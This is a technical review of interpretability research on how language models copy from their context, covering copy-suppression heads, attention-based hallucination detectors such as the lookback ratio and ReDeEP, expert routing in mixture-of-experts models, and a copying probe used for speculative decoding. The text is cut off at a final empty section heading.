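Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, used the naming task to find out which behaviour appears first in training. They examined checkpoints of Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Early in training, all three were more likely to predict the repeated name, "John", than the correct "Mary". At step 2,000, the smallest was right on only 31.7% of prompts, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two names. Its general ability to predict text improved throughout this period.

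To find the cause, Dahiya and Blondin used one set of prompts to select heads that seemed to favour the repeated name, and a second set to test them. They replaced the selected heads' outputs with averages from prompts that repeated no name. The margin improved in every model, so these heads were making the answers worse.

This did not establish that the heads copied the name, because they might have responded to repetition in general. The researchers therefore changed the identity of the name at its source. The text still contained "John" twice, but at the first "John" they replaced the selected heads' value vectors, which carry the information a head reads from a position, with those from a prompt that had "Mary" there. If the heads merely detected repetition, they should still have favoured "John". Instead, their support followed the substituted name:

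| Model | Change in the repeated name's logit | Change in the substituted name's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | −2.03 | +2.26 |
| Pythia-410M | −0.73 | +0.75 |
| Pythia-1B | −0.36 | +0.42 |

Suppression developed later in training. In each fully trained model, Dahiya and Blondin chose the head whose replacement most reduced the preference for the correct name, then traced that head back through training. These heads attend to the second "John" and lower its logit. In Pythia-160M, the head's attention to the second "John" was 0.9% at step 2,000, 85% at step 3,000 and 93% at the end. Its direct effect on the name at those points was −0.03, −1.34 and −6.22.

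The two measurements could differ in sensitivity, so the researchers also applied the same intervention to a group of copying heads and a group of suppressing heads. They used another 160-million-parameter model, which they had trained while saving checkpoints more often. The copying heads were reliably harmful by step 1,800, while the suppressing heads became reliably helpful only at step 6,000.

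They also transplanted the suppressing head's final weights into the early checkpoint and left everything else unchanged. This closed 35% to 68% of the gap between the early and final margins, depending on the model. Training in this one head therefore explains much of the recovery, but not all.

McDougall and colleagues suggested that negative heads may form to correct naive copying by earlier layers. The order in which copying and suppression develop is consistent with that idea but does not prove it. A test would have to change how copying develops and see whether suppression changes too. Dahiya and Blondin found similar early reversals in two GPT-2 models and in OLMo, another open model, but they do not claim that the same heads or mechanism caused them.

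In the released 160-million-parameter model, the copying heads that did harm early in training later became useful. So a list of copying or suppressing heads made at one checkpoint may be wrong for another checkpoint of the same model.

### Suppression as a signal

An auditor can calculate suppression the same way as the copy score, by adding up the suppression heads' direct effects on a word's logit. The calculation should cover every word in the context, including those the model could have copied but didn't. Suppose the context lists invoices 7Q-4418 and 7Q-4432, and the model continues "7Q-44" with "18". The calculation should then include "32" as well as "18".

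| Token | Added by copying heads | Added by suppression heads | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 (written) | +6.0 | −1.5 | +4.5 |
| 32 (not written) | +3.0 | −3.0 | 0.0 |
| pumps (not written) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The net score cannot distinguish "32" from "pumps". The separate scores show that the model's copying heads supported "32" but that suppression cancelled their support. They also show that "18" was copied despite being suppressed, so an auditor should not treat suppression as evidence that a word is new.

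Suppression of this second kind is common in the naming task, where the right answer is a copy. In GPT-2 Small, the negative heads lower the logit of the correct name, but not by enough to change the top prediction. Gupta and colleagues measured the same effect in undamaged models. Suppression heads reduced the correct name's lead by 0.41 logits in GPT-2 XL, or about 9% of the final margin. The reduction was about 25% of the margin in Pythia-410M and 5% in Pythia-12B.

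An auditor cannot tell from suppression alone why earlier layers predicted a word. A copy-suppression head needs only a predicted token that also appears in the context. If the context contains "Turin is in Italy", the head could lower the logit of "Italy" whether earlier layers had copied the word or recalled it from the weights. The auditor would need the copying heads' scores to distinguish copying from recall.

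Few tests cover recent models, and most of them examine related behaviour instead of copy suppression itself. The best evidence comes from *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026), which studied Qwen3-4B, an open model from 2025. The prompts contained twelve sentences labelled with invented words, such as "foo" for pleasant experiences and "bar" for unpleasant ones, followed by a new sentence to label. Gao and Gao found 24 heads that lower the logit of the most recent label. Ablating all 24 raised the correct label's log-probability relative to the other label by 1.39, which multiplies its odds by about four. Ablating 24 random heads raised it by 0.22. Ablating the equivalent set in Llama-3.2-3B raised it by 1.90.

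These heads make the correct label less likely on average, but they also keep the model from favouring whichever label came last. No single head has much influence; the strongest in Qwen3-4B changed the result by only 0.13. An auditor who looked for one dominant head like L10H7 could therefore miss most of the suppression in such a model.

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) examined a larger model, Gemma 3-12B-IT, on prompts where adding a negation changes the answer. The researchers replaced what one head reads from the answer's tokens in the negated prompt with what it reads when the negation is absent. This raised the log-probability of the original answer by 0.129, or its probability by about 14%. The head therefore helps hold back an answer when the prompt is negated, but the effect is small and may be a response to the negation rather than to repetition.

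There is little evidence beyond small models. McDougall and colleagues found the same attention pattern in GPT-2 Medium and weaker signs of suppression in Pythia, but they worked out the mechanism in detail only for GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019. None of these studies measured how well suppression separates copied from composed text, so there is no error rate to base a threshold on.

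## Reading shifts in routing: attention, feed-forward layers and experts

To calculate a copy score or a suppression score, a researcher has to find the right heads and trace their effect on particular words. A coarser approach looks only at where the model gets the information for each token. When a model finishes a phrase of its own and starts copying an invoice number, it may attend more to the invoice, and its feed-forward layers may change the prediction less. This is one kind of routing shift, because the prediction now draws on different positions and components. In a mixture-of-experts model, routing also means the choice of experts for each token, which may shift too.

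Most studies of these shifts look for hallucinations instead of copying. They define a hallucination as a statement that is false or that the source does not support. Exact copies and correct paraphrases are both labeled as not hallucinated, so training a detector on these labels does not teach it to tell them apart.

### The lookback ratio

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, measured how each attention head divides its attention between the prompt and the answer so far. At every step, they computed

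lookback ratio = A_prompt ÷ (A_prompt + A_new),

where A_prompt is the head's average attention per prompt token and A_new is its average attention per token already written.

Suppose a head puts 0.6 of its attention on a prompt of 100 tokens and 0.4 on the 20 tokens of the answer so far. A_prompt is 0.6 ÷ 100 = 0.006 and A_new is 0.4 ÷ 20 = 0.02, so the ratio is 0.006 ÷ 0.026, or 0.23. Most of the attention goes to the prompt, but the ratio is well below a half because the average new token gets over three times as much attention as the average prompt token.

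Averaging per token has the advantage that a head which attends equally to every token scores 0.5, whatever the lengths. But if a head always splits its attention 0.6 to 0.4, its ratio depends heavily on length:

| Prompt tokens | Tokens written so far | Lookback ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.13 |

A rising ratio may therefore mean only that the answer has grown longer. Total attention on the source is an alternative measure, but Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) point out in *AggTruth* that it tends to fall as the model writes, because attention is spread over more tokens. They suggest also giving the detector the source passage's share of all the tokens the model can read, so that it can correct for length.

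Idle heads are another difficulty because they often put their attention on the first token of the text (an attention sink), which is part of the prompt. If a head in the example above puts 0.9 of its attention on that token and 0.1 on the answer, its ratio is 0.64, even though it gets no useful information from the prompt.

The ratio also tracks copying poorly in two cases from the invoice example. To write "720", the model has to attend to "three" and "240" in the invoice, so the ratio may be high even though "720" is composed. If the summary mentions 7Q-4418 a second time, the model may copy it from the first mention in the summary, which would make the ratio low for copied text.

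### Detecting unsupported text with the ratio

Chuang and colleagues averaged each head's ratio over a span of text and trained a logistic regression classifier on the averages from all 1,024 heads in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, rather than setting a threshold on any one head. The text came from the model's summaries of 1,000 news articles and its answers to 2,655 questions about supplied documents. GPT-4o marked the unsupported parts, and its judgments agreed with people's in 97% of a sample of 70 summaries.

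The researchers tested the classifier in two ways. The easier test used spans that were wholly supported or wholly unsupported. The harder test used eight-token windows, which counted as unsupported if any part was unsupported. A live detector would have to do the harder task, because the start of an error isn't known in advance. The table gives AUROC for the lookback ratios and for a classifier trained on hidden states from layer 28.

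| Trained on → tested on | Spans: lookback | Spans: hidden states | Windows: lookback | Windows: hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions → questions | 0.912 | 0.914 | 0.871 | 0.973 |
| Questions → summaries | 0.853 | 0.836 | 0.661 | 0.577 |
| Summaries → summaries | 0.888 | 0.833 | 0.853 | 0.952 |
| Summaries → questions | 0.820 | 0.847 | 0.660 | 0.588 |

Hidden states worked better on windows from a familiar task. Both classifiers lost much of their accuracy on windows from a new task, but the one using lookback ratios lost less. It also partly transferred to a larger model. Chuang and colleagues fitted a linear map from the 1,600 heads of LLaMA-2-13B-Chat to the 1,024 heads of the smaller model, then applied the smaller model's classifier without retraining it. On marked spans from a new task, it scored 0.735 for summaries and 0.782 for questions, compared with 0.840 and 0.843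 for a classifier trained on the larger model.

They also used the classifier to choose between drafts. The smaller model wrote eight versions of the next eight tokens, and the program kept the version with the best score. On XSum, the share of summaries without unsupported claims rose from 49.0% to 58.6%. A text-only checker achieved 59.0%, so the internal signal did no better than the text alone. However, the text-only checker was trained on about 731,000 labelled examples, and the lookback classifier on only 1,000.

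The lookback classifier did less well in later tests by Matys and colleagues, who retrained it on LLaMA-2's answers to their own selection of articles and questions. When trained on summaries and tested on two sets of questions, it scored 0.523 and 0.521, close to chance. They suggest that the method lacks robustness because it counts attention to the whole prompt, including the instructions and the question, which vary from task to task. Their own method, which uses selected heads and adds up only the attention to the source passage, scored 0.724 and 0.660 on the same questions.

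Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*, retested the ratio on Chuang and colleagues' data. They split the data so that no text appeared in both the training and test sets, and scored individual tokens. Their own detector, CHARM, represents the tokens as points in a graph, linked by attention weights, and trains a second neural network on that graph.

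| Signal | Questions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token probabilities | 0.498 | 0.544 |
| Hidden states, layer 24 | 0.730 | 0.713 |
| Lookback ratios | 0.719 | 0.744 |
| CHARM, attention only | 0.748 | 0.754 |

The much richer method gained at most 0.03 over the lookback ratios, which suggests that the ratios capture most of what this kind of detector can get from attention. Hidden states scored about 0.97 on windows in the original study. Single tokens are harder to classify than windows, but some of the earlier advantage may also have come from text that appeared in both the training and test data.

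A model computes its attention before the program picks the next token, so the attention pattern at that step is the same whichever token the program picks. Matys and colleagues therefore describe each token by the attention pattern of the following step, when the token is part of the input. That may suit a detector of errors, but for copying, the evidence that a head fetched "4418" from the invoice is in the attention pattern of the step that produced "4418".

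### ReDeEP's two scores

Attention does not show what the feed-forward layers add. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, therefore built separate scores for attention heads and feed-forward layers. They studied answers generated with retrieved documents, and only cases in which the documents were correct and relevant, so that a wrong source could not explain the model's errors.

The external context score belongs to one head at one step:

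1. Take the 10% of document tokens to which the head attends most.
2. Average their hidden states after the last layer.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between this average and the hidden state of the current token. It is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated.

The parametric knowledge score measures how much a single feed-forward layer changes the model's next-token prediction. The researchers convert the hidden state into next-token probabilities just before and just after the layer, as if the model ended there. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is zero if the layer leaves the prediction unchanged.

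Sun and colleagues describe both scores as proxies, and neither measures copying or recall directly. A feed-forward layer that helped to multiply three by 240 would raise the parametric knowledge score, even though the model composed "720". A faithful paraphrase could have a high external context score because its hidden states resemble those of the source. An exact copy may not have an external context score close to 1, because the hidden states being compared are used to predict different tokens. If the model has written "7Q-" and a head attends to "44" in the invoice, the final hidden state at "44" is used to predict "18", while the current one is used to predict "44".

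The researchers compared truthful and hallucinated answers from LLaMA-2-7B-Chat in RAGTruth, a hand-annotated dataset. On average, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had a higher external context score on the truthful answers. Later feed-forward layers had a higher parametric knowledge score on the hallucinated answers.

They then asked which components these were. They define copying heads as heads whose weights raise the logit of whatever token the head attends to. A head's copying score had a correlation of 0.41 with the difference in its external context score between truthful and hallucinated answers. This correlation is moderate, so many heads whose scores are linked to hallucination are not strong copiers. "Knowledge" layers are the later feed-forward layers whose scores correlate with hallucination. The name is based on that correlation, not on a test of which facts the layers hold.

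Sun and colleagues also checked whether the heads had attended to the wrong part of the document when the model hallucinated. GPT-4o judged that they had attended to the right part in 77.5% of cases. The information was there but did not reach the output, and the researchers suggest that copy-suppression heads may have removed it. A detector that measured only attention to the source could miss such errors.

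### Interventions and detection results

To test whether the model uses these components, the researchers replaced the attention of the 32 strongest copying heads with noise, then did the same to other heads in the same layers for comparison. They also multiplied the output of five knowledge layers by ten and compared the effect with that of doing the same to neighbouring layers. In both tests, altering the chosen components changed the model's loss on truthful answers much more than altering the comparison components did.

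The model's truthful answers therefore depend on these heads, and a large increase in these layers' output disrupts those answers. But a tenfold increase is far outside normal operation, and the tests measured changes to truthful answers, so they do not show how often the same components cause hallucinations in ordinary use.

Sun and colleagues made another comparison relevant to doubly supplied tokens, between hallucinated answers and truthful ones that the model could also give without the documents. The knowledge layers added less on the truthful answers, and the copying heads' external context scores were higher. The parametric knowledge score can therefore be low even when the weights already contain the answer.

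The ReDeEP detector combines the scores:

hallucination score = α × (sum of the knowledge layers' scores) − β × (sum of the copying heads' scores),

with positive weights α and β fitted by regression. One version works token by token. The other splits the documents and the answer into chunks, uses attention to pair them, and compares each pair with a separate text-embedding model. The chunk version is therefore partly a text comparison. The table gives AUROC on RAGTruth and on a second dataset, Dolly.

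| Dataset and model | ReDeEP, tokens | ReDeEP, chunks | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, LLaMA-2-7B | 0.733 | 0.746 | 0.729 |
| RAGTruth, LLaMA-2-13B | 0.818 | 0.824 | 0.809 |
| RAGTruth, LLaMA-3-8B | 0.752 | 0.729 | 0.709 |
| Dolly, LLaMA-2-7B | 0.688 | 0.795 | 0.711 |
| Dolly, LLaMA-2-13B | 0.723 | 0.842 | 0.721 |
| Dolly, LLaMA-3-8B | 0.670 | 0.735 | 0.704 |

The token version, which relies on internal signals alone, had a clear lead only on RAGTruth with LLaMA-3-8B. On RAGTruth with LLaMA-2-7B, the best other method, RAGAS, came within 0.004 of it. RAGAS compares the answer with the documents and uses no internal signals. The chunk version did much better on Dolly, where its embedding model may have helped.

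All the methods tested against ReDeEP date from 2024 or earlier, and the lookback ratio is not among them. These results therefore do not show how ReDeEP compares with CHARM, AggTruth or the detectors of 2026.

Sun and colleagues also used the score to change the model's answers. Whenever a token's score passed a threshold, they strengthened the copying heads and weakened the knowledge layers. GPT-4o rated the resulting answers somewhat more truthful.

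### How a router chooses experts

In a mixture-of-experts layer, a small matrix called the router turns the hidden state *h* of each token into one score per expert:

scores = W × h.

The layer keeps the *k* experts with the highest scores, converts those scores into weights that add up to one, and adds the experts' weighted outputs to the hidden state. For example, if four experts score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0 and *k* is 2, the layer runs the first two, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and skips the others. OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model used in several of these studies, has 64 experts in each layer and runs eight per token.

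Counting which experts a model uses most while it copies may not reveal which ones specialise in copying, because developers usually train routers to spread tokens evenly over the experts so that none goes unused. Bai, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* that this balancing hides specialisation, because the router cannot always send a token to the most useful expert.

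### Experts that help a model use its context

Bai and colleagues' method, RouterLens, retrains a model's router while keeping everything else frozen, including the experts. They trained the router on questions whose answers were in a supplied passage, then counted how often it selected each expert. They called the most frequently selected ones in each layer "context-faithful experts."

The table shows results on NQ-Swap, a set of questions with passages in which a false answer replaces the true one. A model gets credit for giving the passage's answer word for word.

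| Model | Correct before | Correct after retraining the router |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 28.1% | 76.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 27.4% | 82.2% |
| MiniCPM-MoE-8x2B | 42.8% | 71.7% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 16.3% | 64.1% |

Only the choice among experts had changed, so the experts could already produce the correct answers. But some of the gain may have little to do with the passage. OLMoE improved just as much on SQuAD, where the passages are true, from 26.6% to 80.5%. Answers with extra words are scored as wrong, so the router may partly have learned to favour short answers.

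Bai and colleagues tested the experts' importance by blocking them in the retrained models. Accuracy on NQ-Swap fell by 73.2% in OLMoE and 44.2% in MiniCPM. It fell less when they instead blocked an equal number of experts that the original router had favoured. This comparison is biased towards their hypothesis, because the new router relies most on the experts it chooses most often, so blocking those would do more harm whatever they specialised in.

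In their middle and later layers, the retrained models also put more attention weight on the passage, especially on the answer within it. Changing the experts in one layer changes the hidden states that later attention heads take as input, so the two kinds of routing shift can occur together. An auditor who saw both would therefore not have two independent pieces of evidence.

The context-faithful experts also differed between tasks. When Bai and colleagues plotted how often each example used them, the datasets formed separate clusters. A router trained on one dataset still improved results on the others, so the tasks had something in common, but they did not all rely on a single group of experts for using the context.

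The main drawback for an audit is that the method identifies experts only after retraining. The original router may send tokens to the same experts for other reasons, so their activity in the unmodified model cannot yet be used as a signal. NQ-Swap's answers are also too short to distinguish copying from other uses of the passage.

### One expert, many unrelated uses

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) explain in *RouterInterp* why an expert's activity is hard to interpret. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that split hidden states into many separate features, to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose each expert. They then sorted descriptions of the features into about 50 groups by meaning.

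If each expert handled one subject, its 20 features should fall into one group. On average, they fell into 11.3 groups in one layer of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and 10.8 in one layer of OLMoE. Random assignment would give about 16.6. The experts are therefore somewhat coherent, but each also serves many unrelated purposes. For example, one responded both to instructions in C and C++ code and to herbs and spices.

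This need not conflict with experiments in which a few experts control a behaviour. Lasy and colleagues cite Fayyaz and colleagues (2026), who could switch a model's safety refusals on and off by ablating a small set of experts. Such a result shows that the experts take part in the behaviour, but they may also do much else. Similarly, an expert that helps with copying might also be active on many tokens that the model composes.

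### A detector built on router signals

Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026), in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, let a classifier find useful combinations of signals. Their detector, InnerExpert, combines router signals with scores from hidden states and attention. The router signals include:

- **Router entropy**, which is high when the router's scores do not clearly favour any expert.
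- **Expert similarity**, which is low when the chosen experts produce different outputs for the same token.
- **Spread of expert usage**, which measures how evenly the answer so far has used the experts.

The detector's training data came from questions about news from 2024 and 2025. The model answered each question once with the evidence in its prompt and once without, and another language model marked the hallucinated parts of the answers. The test questions came from the first half of 2026 and from four other datasets. The table gives average AUROC for whole answers and for single tokens.

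| Signal | OLMoE: answers | OLMoE: tokens | Gemma 4: answers | Gemma 4: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router entropy | 0.565 | 0.574 | 0.327 | 0.446 |
| Expert similarity | 0.397 | 0.442 | 0.717 | 0.437 |
| Usage spread, entropy | 0.613 | 0.574 | 0.884 | 0.591 |
| Usage spread, Gini impurity | 0.599 | 0.561 | 0.824 | 0.626 |
| Usage spread, inverse Herfindahl | 0.685 | 0.675 | 0.784 | 0.602 |
| Hidden-state score | 0.817 | 0.605 | 0.722 | 0.551 |
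| InnerExpert, all signals | 0.882 | 0.736 | 0.912 | 0.753 |

No single router signal worked well on both models. Higher router entropy was associated with hallucination in OLMoE but with sound answers in Gemma 4, so a threshold set on one model would be unreliable on the other. Combining the signals helped, especially for classifying single tokens. HaluNet, the strongest competing method on Gemma 4, classifies whole answers without router signals. It scored 0.901 on Gemma 4, compared with 0.912 for InnerExpert, and 0.851 on OLMoE, compared with 0.882. Reading all the signals and running the classifier roughly tripled the time needed to generate text.

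Two of the usage measures show how fragile the single-signal figures are. If *S* is the sum of the squared usage shares, Gini impurity is 1 − S and the inverse Herfindahl index is 1 ÷ S. Both rise when *S* falls, so within one layer they rank tokens in the same order and have the same AUROC. Yet their token scores on OLMoE are 0.561 and 0.675. The difference must come from how the researchers combined the layers.

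Expert usage also accumulates over an answer. OLMoE has used only eight experts in a layer after one token, and that number can't fall as the answer continues. Like the lookback ratio, these measures may therefore partly track how far the answer has progressed.

The detector would also be a poor guide to copying because it is designed to estimate uncertainty. Fonseca and colleagues note that detectors of this type assign low uncertainty to an error that the model repeats from a retrieved document. The detector should also assign low uncertainty to accurate copied text and to facts that the model recalls with confidence.

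### Does routing reflect more than the hidden state?

Earlier researchers had concluded that routers respond mainly to a token's identity and position, regardless of the surrounding text. *Routing in Sparsely-gated Language Models responds to Context* (Arnold, Fietta and Yesilbas, 2024) tested this in Switch transformers, which have an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. The study measured how similarly the router treated two words and compared the result with people's ratings of how similar the words were.

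Showing the words in sentences raised the average correlation from 0.28 to 0.38 in the encoder, but only from 0.21 to 0.23 in the decoder. The decoder correlation rose by about 0.1 in models with 64 or 128 experts per layer but fell by half in the model with 32. The decoder, which writes the text, therefore gave a less consistent signal than the encoder. Most current language models have no separate encoder, so the result may not carry over to them.

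Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, found a clearer effect of context in gpt-oss-20b. In the first layer, the word "apple" activated similar experts in everyday text and in code, but the overlap shrank in later layers. The researchers explain this by how the router works, without supposing that experts specialise in subjects. The router only multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, so tokens with similar hidden states must get similar scores and tend to go to the same experts. They proved a bound on the difference in scores and confirmed the pattern in five models. Tokens with very different hidden states can also share experts.

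Expert choices therefore give a copying detector no information that is missing from the hidden state entering the router. If the experts shift while the model copies, the hidden state has changed, and a probe could look for that change directly. Expert choices might still provide a compact summary that carries over better to new tasks, as the lookback ratios did in Chuang and colleagues' tests, but that would have to be tested separately.

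Wang and colleagues also found that routing on the prompt does not predict routing during generation. They gave Ling-mini, another open mixture-of-experts model, pairs of requests that differed in one respect, such as whether a concept should be explained in plain or mathematical language. Expert usage was nearly identical within each pair while the model processed the prompts. During generation, it stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others.

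The same problem appeared in gpt-oss-20b. While the model read its input, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated almost the same experts in the later layers. The researchers removed 20 of the 32 experts from each of the last two layers. Loss rose by less than 10% on prompts alone, but it rose substantially when the text included answers, whether or not the model had written them. Because an expert that seems dispensable on a prompt can still matter in the answer, anyone looking for copying experts has to record which experts are active while the model is producing the copy.

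In another experiment, the closest to a test of repetition, they repeated unrelated texts up to 12 times in the input and compared which experts the model used to read them. With more repetition, expert usage on texts from different subjects became about as similar as usage on texts from the same subject. Repetition in a prompt can change routing before the model has copied anything, so a detector trained on repetitive prompts might learn to recognise those prompts rather than the copying itself.

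### A direct test of experts during copying

These experiments concern how much a model relies on its context, whether its statements have support, and how it processes repeated input. None of them compares expert choices on copied tokens with those on composed tokens, so it remains unclear whether any change in expert choices is specific to copying.

A direct test would need to hold the words constant, because copied text contains many names and numbers and routing depends on token identity. A researcher could do this with teacher forcing, supplying the answer "Invoice 7Q-4418" after two prompts of equal length, one containing that invoice number and one containing a different number.

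A difference in experts between the two runs might still reflect how predictable the number is, since the model gives "4418" a high probability only after the matching invoice. The researcher would also need to test text that is predictable for another reason, such as a famous passage the model has memorised. If the experts shifted in the same way on that passage, the shift would be a sign of confidence, not copying. If they shifted only with the matching invoice, the shift would be a candidate signal of copying, which the researcher could then check on answers the model writes freely.

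## Training a probe to detect copying

Eisenstadt and colleagues use a probe to detect copying from a language model's hidden states. Their system for faster text generation, SwitchSD, uses the probe to decide when to draft the model's next tokens from its context. The probe is the most direct test so far of whether hidden states distinguish copied tokens from others. They also make the stronger claim that it detects the model's intention to copy.

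### Why a match is not enough

In speculative decoding, a fast method drafts several tokens and the large model checks them. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it would not have written, then adds one of its own. The fast method can be a small neural network, such as EAGLE3, that predicts the large model's next tokens, or a search of the context that finds an earlier occurrence of the last few tokens and proposes whatever followed it. The search takes almost no computation and works well when the large model repeats long passages, for example when it changes a few lines of a program and reproduces the rest.

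Even when recent text matches an earlier passage, the model may not continue as that passage did. Eisenstadt and colleagues call such a match an accidental repetition. For example, the variable *n* may appear many times in a mathematical derivation, followed by something different each time. Copying after every match produces drafts that the model rejects at the first token. In tasks that require a lot of reasoning, accidental repetitions trigger more than half of all copying attempts.

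Text matching cannot tell in advance whether a model is copying a passage or only happens to match it. Suppose the context includes a letter that ends "Please do not hesitate to contact us before Friday", and the model has just written "Please do not hesitate to contact us". A text matcher finds seven matching words whether the model is quoting the letter or using a stock phrase, because the two cases differ only in the words that come next.

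In *Hybrid Spark*, Ranjan and Venkitesh (2026) measured how often a match leads to a copy. They drafted from the context whenever at least the last five tokens had occurred before. On general text, Qwen3-4B accepted the first drafted token 76% of the time. After accepting that token, it usually kept copying, and the acceptance rate rose to 96% by the fifteenth token. When the two best matches predicted different next tokens, the model accepted the first drafted token only 24% of the time, compared with 81% otherwise.

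Long copies are much rarer than matches. Su, Majchrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Verified Decoding*, found that 4.8% of drafts copied from earlier text would have saved at least six tokens for Qwen3-8B, and 8.9% for Llama-3.1-8B.

However, a rejected draft does not prove that the match was accidental. When a model finishes quoting a sentence, its last five tokens match the source, but the next one may not. A draft can also fail in the middle of a copy. *CoPyro* (Zheng and Li, 2026) gives the example of two calls to the same function with different inputs but otherwise identical arguments. The model rejects the draft at the name of the input, even though the rest of the draft may be correct. Accepted length is therefore an imperfect measure of whether the model was copying, though it is a good measure of whether a draft saved time.

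### Building the probe

Ordinary text contains few long repetitions, so Eisenstadt and colleagues had Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write 1,000 prompts of 17 types. The prompts ranged from requests for an exact copy to requests with nothing to copy.

| Amount of copying | Share of prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 10.6% | output a user's record exactly as given |
| Medium | 11.7% | summarise a passage and include two exact quotes |
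| Light or none | 77.7% | describe a world where people can share dreams |

The model under study completed the prompts, producing hundreds of thousands of tokens with their hidden states. The researchers labelled a token as copied if it belonged to a run of at least five tokens that also appeared earlier in the context, and as not copied otherwise.

For each layer, they fitted a linear probe without a constant term. They tried hidden states from two points in each layer, just after the attention module added its output and just after the feed-forward network added its own. They trained the probes on 800 of the prompts and used the other 200 to choose the layer and threshold with the highest F1 score. For Llama-3.1-8B, they chose layer 14 of 32 and a threshold of about 0.4.

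### Agreement with the labels

The chosen probe had an AUROC above 0.99, although AUROC can look very high when copied tokens are rare. The F1 scores are more informative. The researchers tested probes trained on three kinds of text on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions:

| Training text | F1 on MT-Bench |
|---|---|
| Random tokens, repeated | 0.65 |
| Wikipedia articles (WikiText-103) | 0.81 |
| The model's own answers to the 1,000 prompts | 0.87 |

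Eisenstadt and colleagues conclude that a probe needs examples of intentional copying, because training on repetition alone gives worse results. But the three kinds of training text differ in other ways. Random tokens look nothing like chat, so a probe trained on them is tested on hidden states very unlike those it learned from. The Wikipedia articles are ordinary prose written by people, whereas the model itself wrote the answers in the third set and on MT-Bench. The gain from 0.81 to 0.87 may come from this closer resemblance between training and test text.

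Probes worked better on hidden states taken after attention than on those taken after the feed-forward network, and they worked best in the middle layers. One would expect this if the probe relied on the output of induction heads. But the comparison does not isolate attention, because the hidden state after the attention module in layer 14 also contains everything that the feed-forward networks in earlier layers added.

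The F1 scores leave out an obvious competitor, a text matcher that flags a token if it completes a run of five tokens found earlier in the context. By the labelling rule, every one of its flags is correct. It misses only the first four tokens of each copied run. If the runs have an average length of *L* tokens, the matcher finds a share (L − 4) ÷ L of the copied tokens, which gives

F1 = (L − 4) ÷ (L − 2).

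That is 0.75 for runs averaging 10 tokens and 0.89 for runs averaging 20. The matcher would therefore exceed the probe's 0.87 if the copied runs in MT-Bench averaged more than about 17 tokens. On these labels, the probe has an advantage only at the start of a run, where the matcher cannot yet detect a match.

### Sorting good matches from bad ones

SwitchSD instead uses the probe to predict whether a match will lead to a long copy. The system copies only if the probe's score reaches the threshold and the last five tokens occur earlier in the context. It then collects up to ten continuations of those earlier occurrences, each up to 20 tokens long, and the large model checks them together. If either condition fails, a neural drafter such as EAGLE3 writes the draft.

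Eisenstadt and colleagues measured what the probe contributes by running Llama-3.1-8B on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, and testing copied drafts regardless of the probe's score. The model accepted the full 20-token draft in 30.0% of cases when the probe was active and in 4.7% when it was inactive. In the inactive cases, most drafts gained two tokens or fewer.

This result is more interesting than the F1 score. Under the training labels, any token that completes a five-token match counts as copied, so a probe that reproduced its labels perfectly would be active after every such match and could not distinguish matches where copying would succeed from those where it would fail. If the copied drafts in this comparison all followed five-token matches, as SwitchSD's own rule requires, then the probe was wrong by its labels whenever it was inactive. But copying failed in most of those cases,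 so the probe must have learned something more useful than its labels.

It may still have learned a property of the match, such as its length. Ranjan and Venkitesh found that when a match extended back more than 30 tokens, Qwen3-4B accepted every position of the draft over 99% of the time. After shorter matches of at least 15 tokens, it accepted the first token 86% of the time and later ones 89–96% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives the chance that the model accepts a whole 15-token draft:

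- after a match of more than 30 tokens, at least 0.99^15, or 86%;
- after a shorter one, about 0.86 × 0.93^14, or 31%.

Match length alone can thus greatly change how often a full draft succeeds. A probe that responded more strongly to longer matches would produce a gap like the one between 30.0% and 4.7%, though these figures come from another model and other text. Ruling this out would require comparing active and inactive cases with the same match length.

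The probe also helped in ordinary use. The table compares SwitchSD on Llama-3.1-8B with an earlier system that copies whenever it finds a match and otherwise uses EAGLE3. The last column gives SwitchSD's speedup over EAGLE3 alone.

| Task | Match only: steps that copy | Match only: tokens accepted | SwitchSD: steps that copy | SwitchSD: tokens accepted | Gain over EAGLE3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
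| Programming (HumanEval) | 27.3% | 1.83 | 14.2% | 5.88 | 13% |
| Mathematics (Math500) | 30.3% | 2.09 | 17.9% | 5.39 | 12% |
| News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | 14.2% | 1.50 | 10.6% | 2.84 | 9% |

SwitchSD copied less often but kept two to three times as many tokens when it did. The 13% gain is the largest in the main results, slightly below the 15% reported in the abstract. Gains for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-8B were between 2% and 10%. Checking up to ten continuations at once can also lengthen the accepted draft, so the accepted lengths do not measure the probe's effect alone. A version of SwitchSD with the five-token rule but without the probe would give the clearest comparison.

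The gain also depends on how the program picks tokens. On HumanEval, it fell from 13% when the program always took the most likely token to 5% when it sampled at a temperature of 1, which draws tokens according to the model's own probabilities. More random choices end copies sooner, and a probe on the hidden state cannot predict a random draw.

### Intention or readiness

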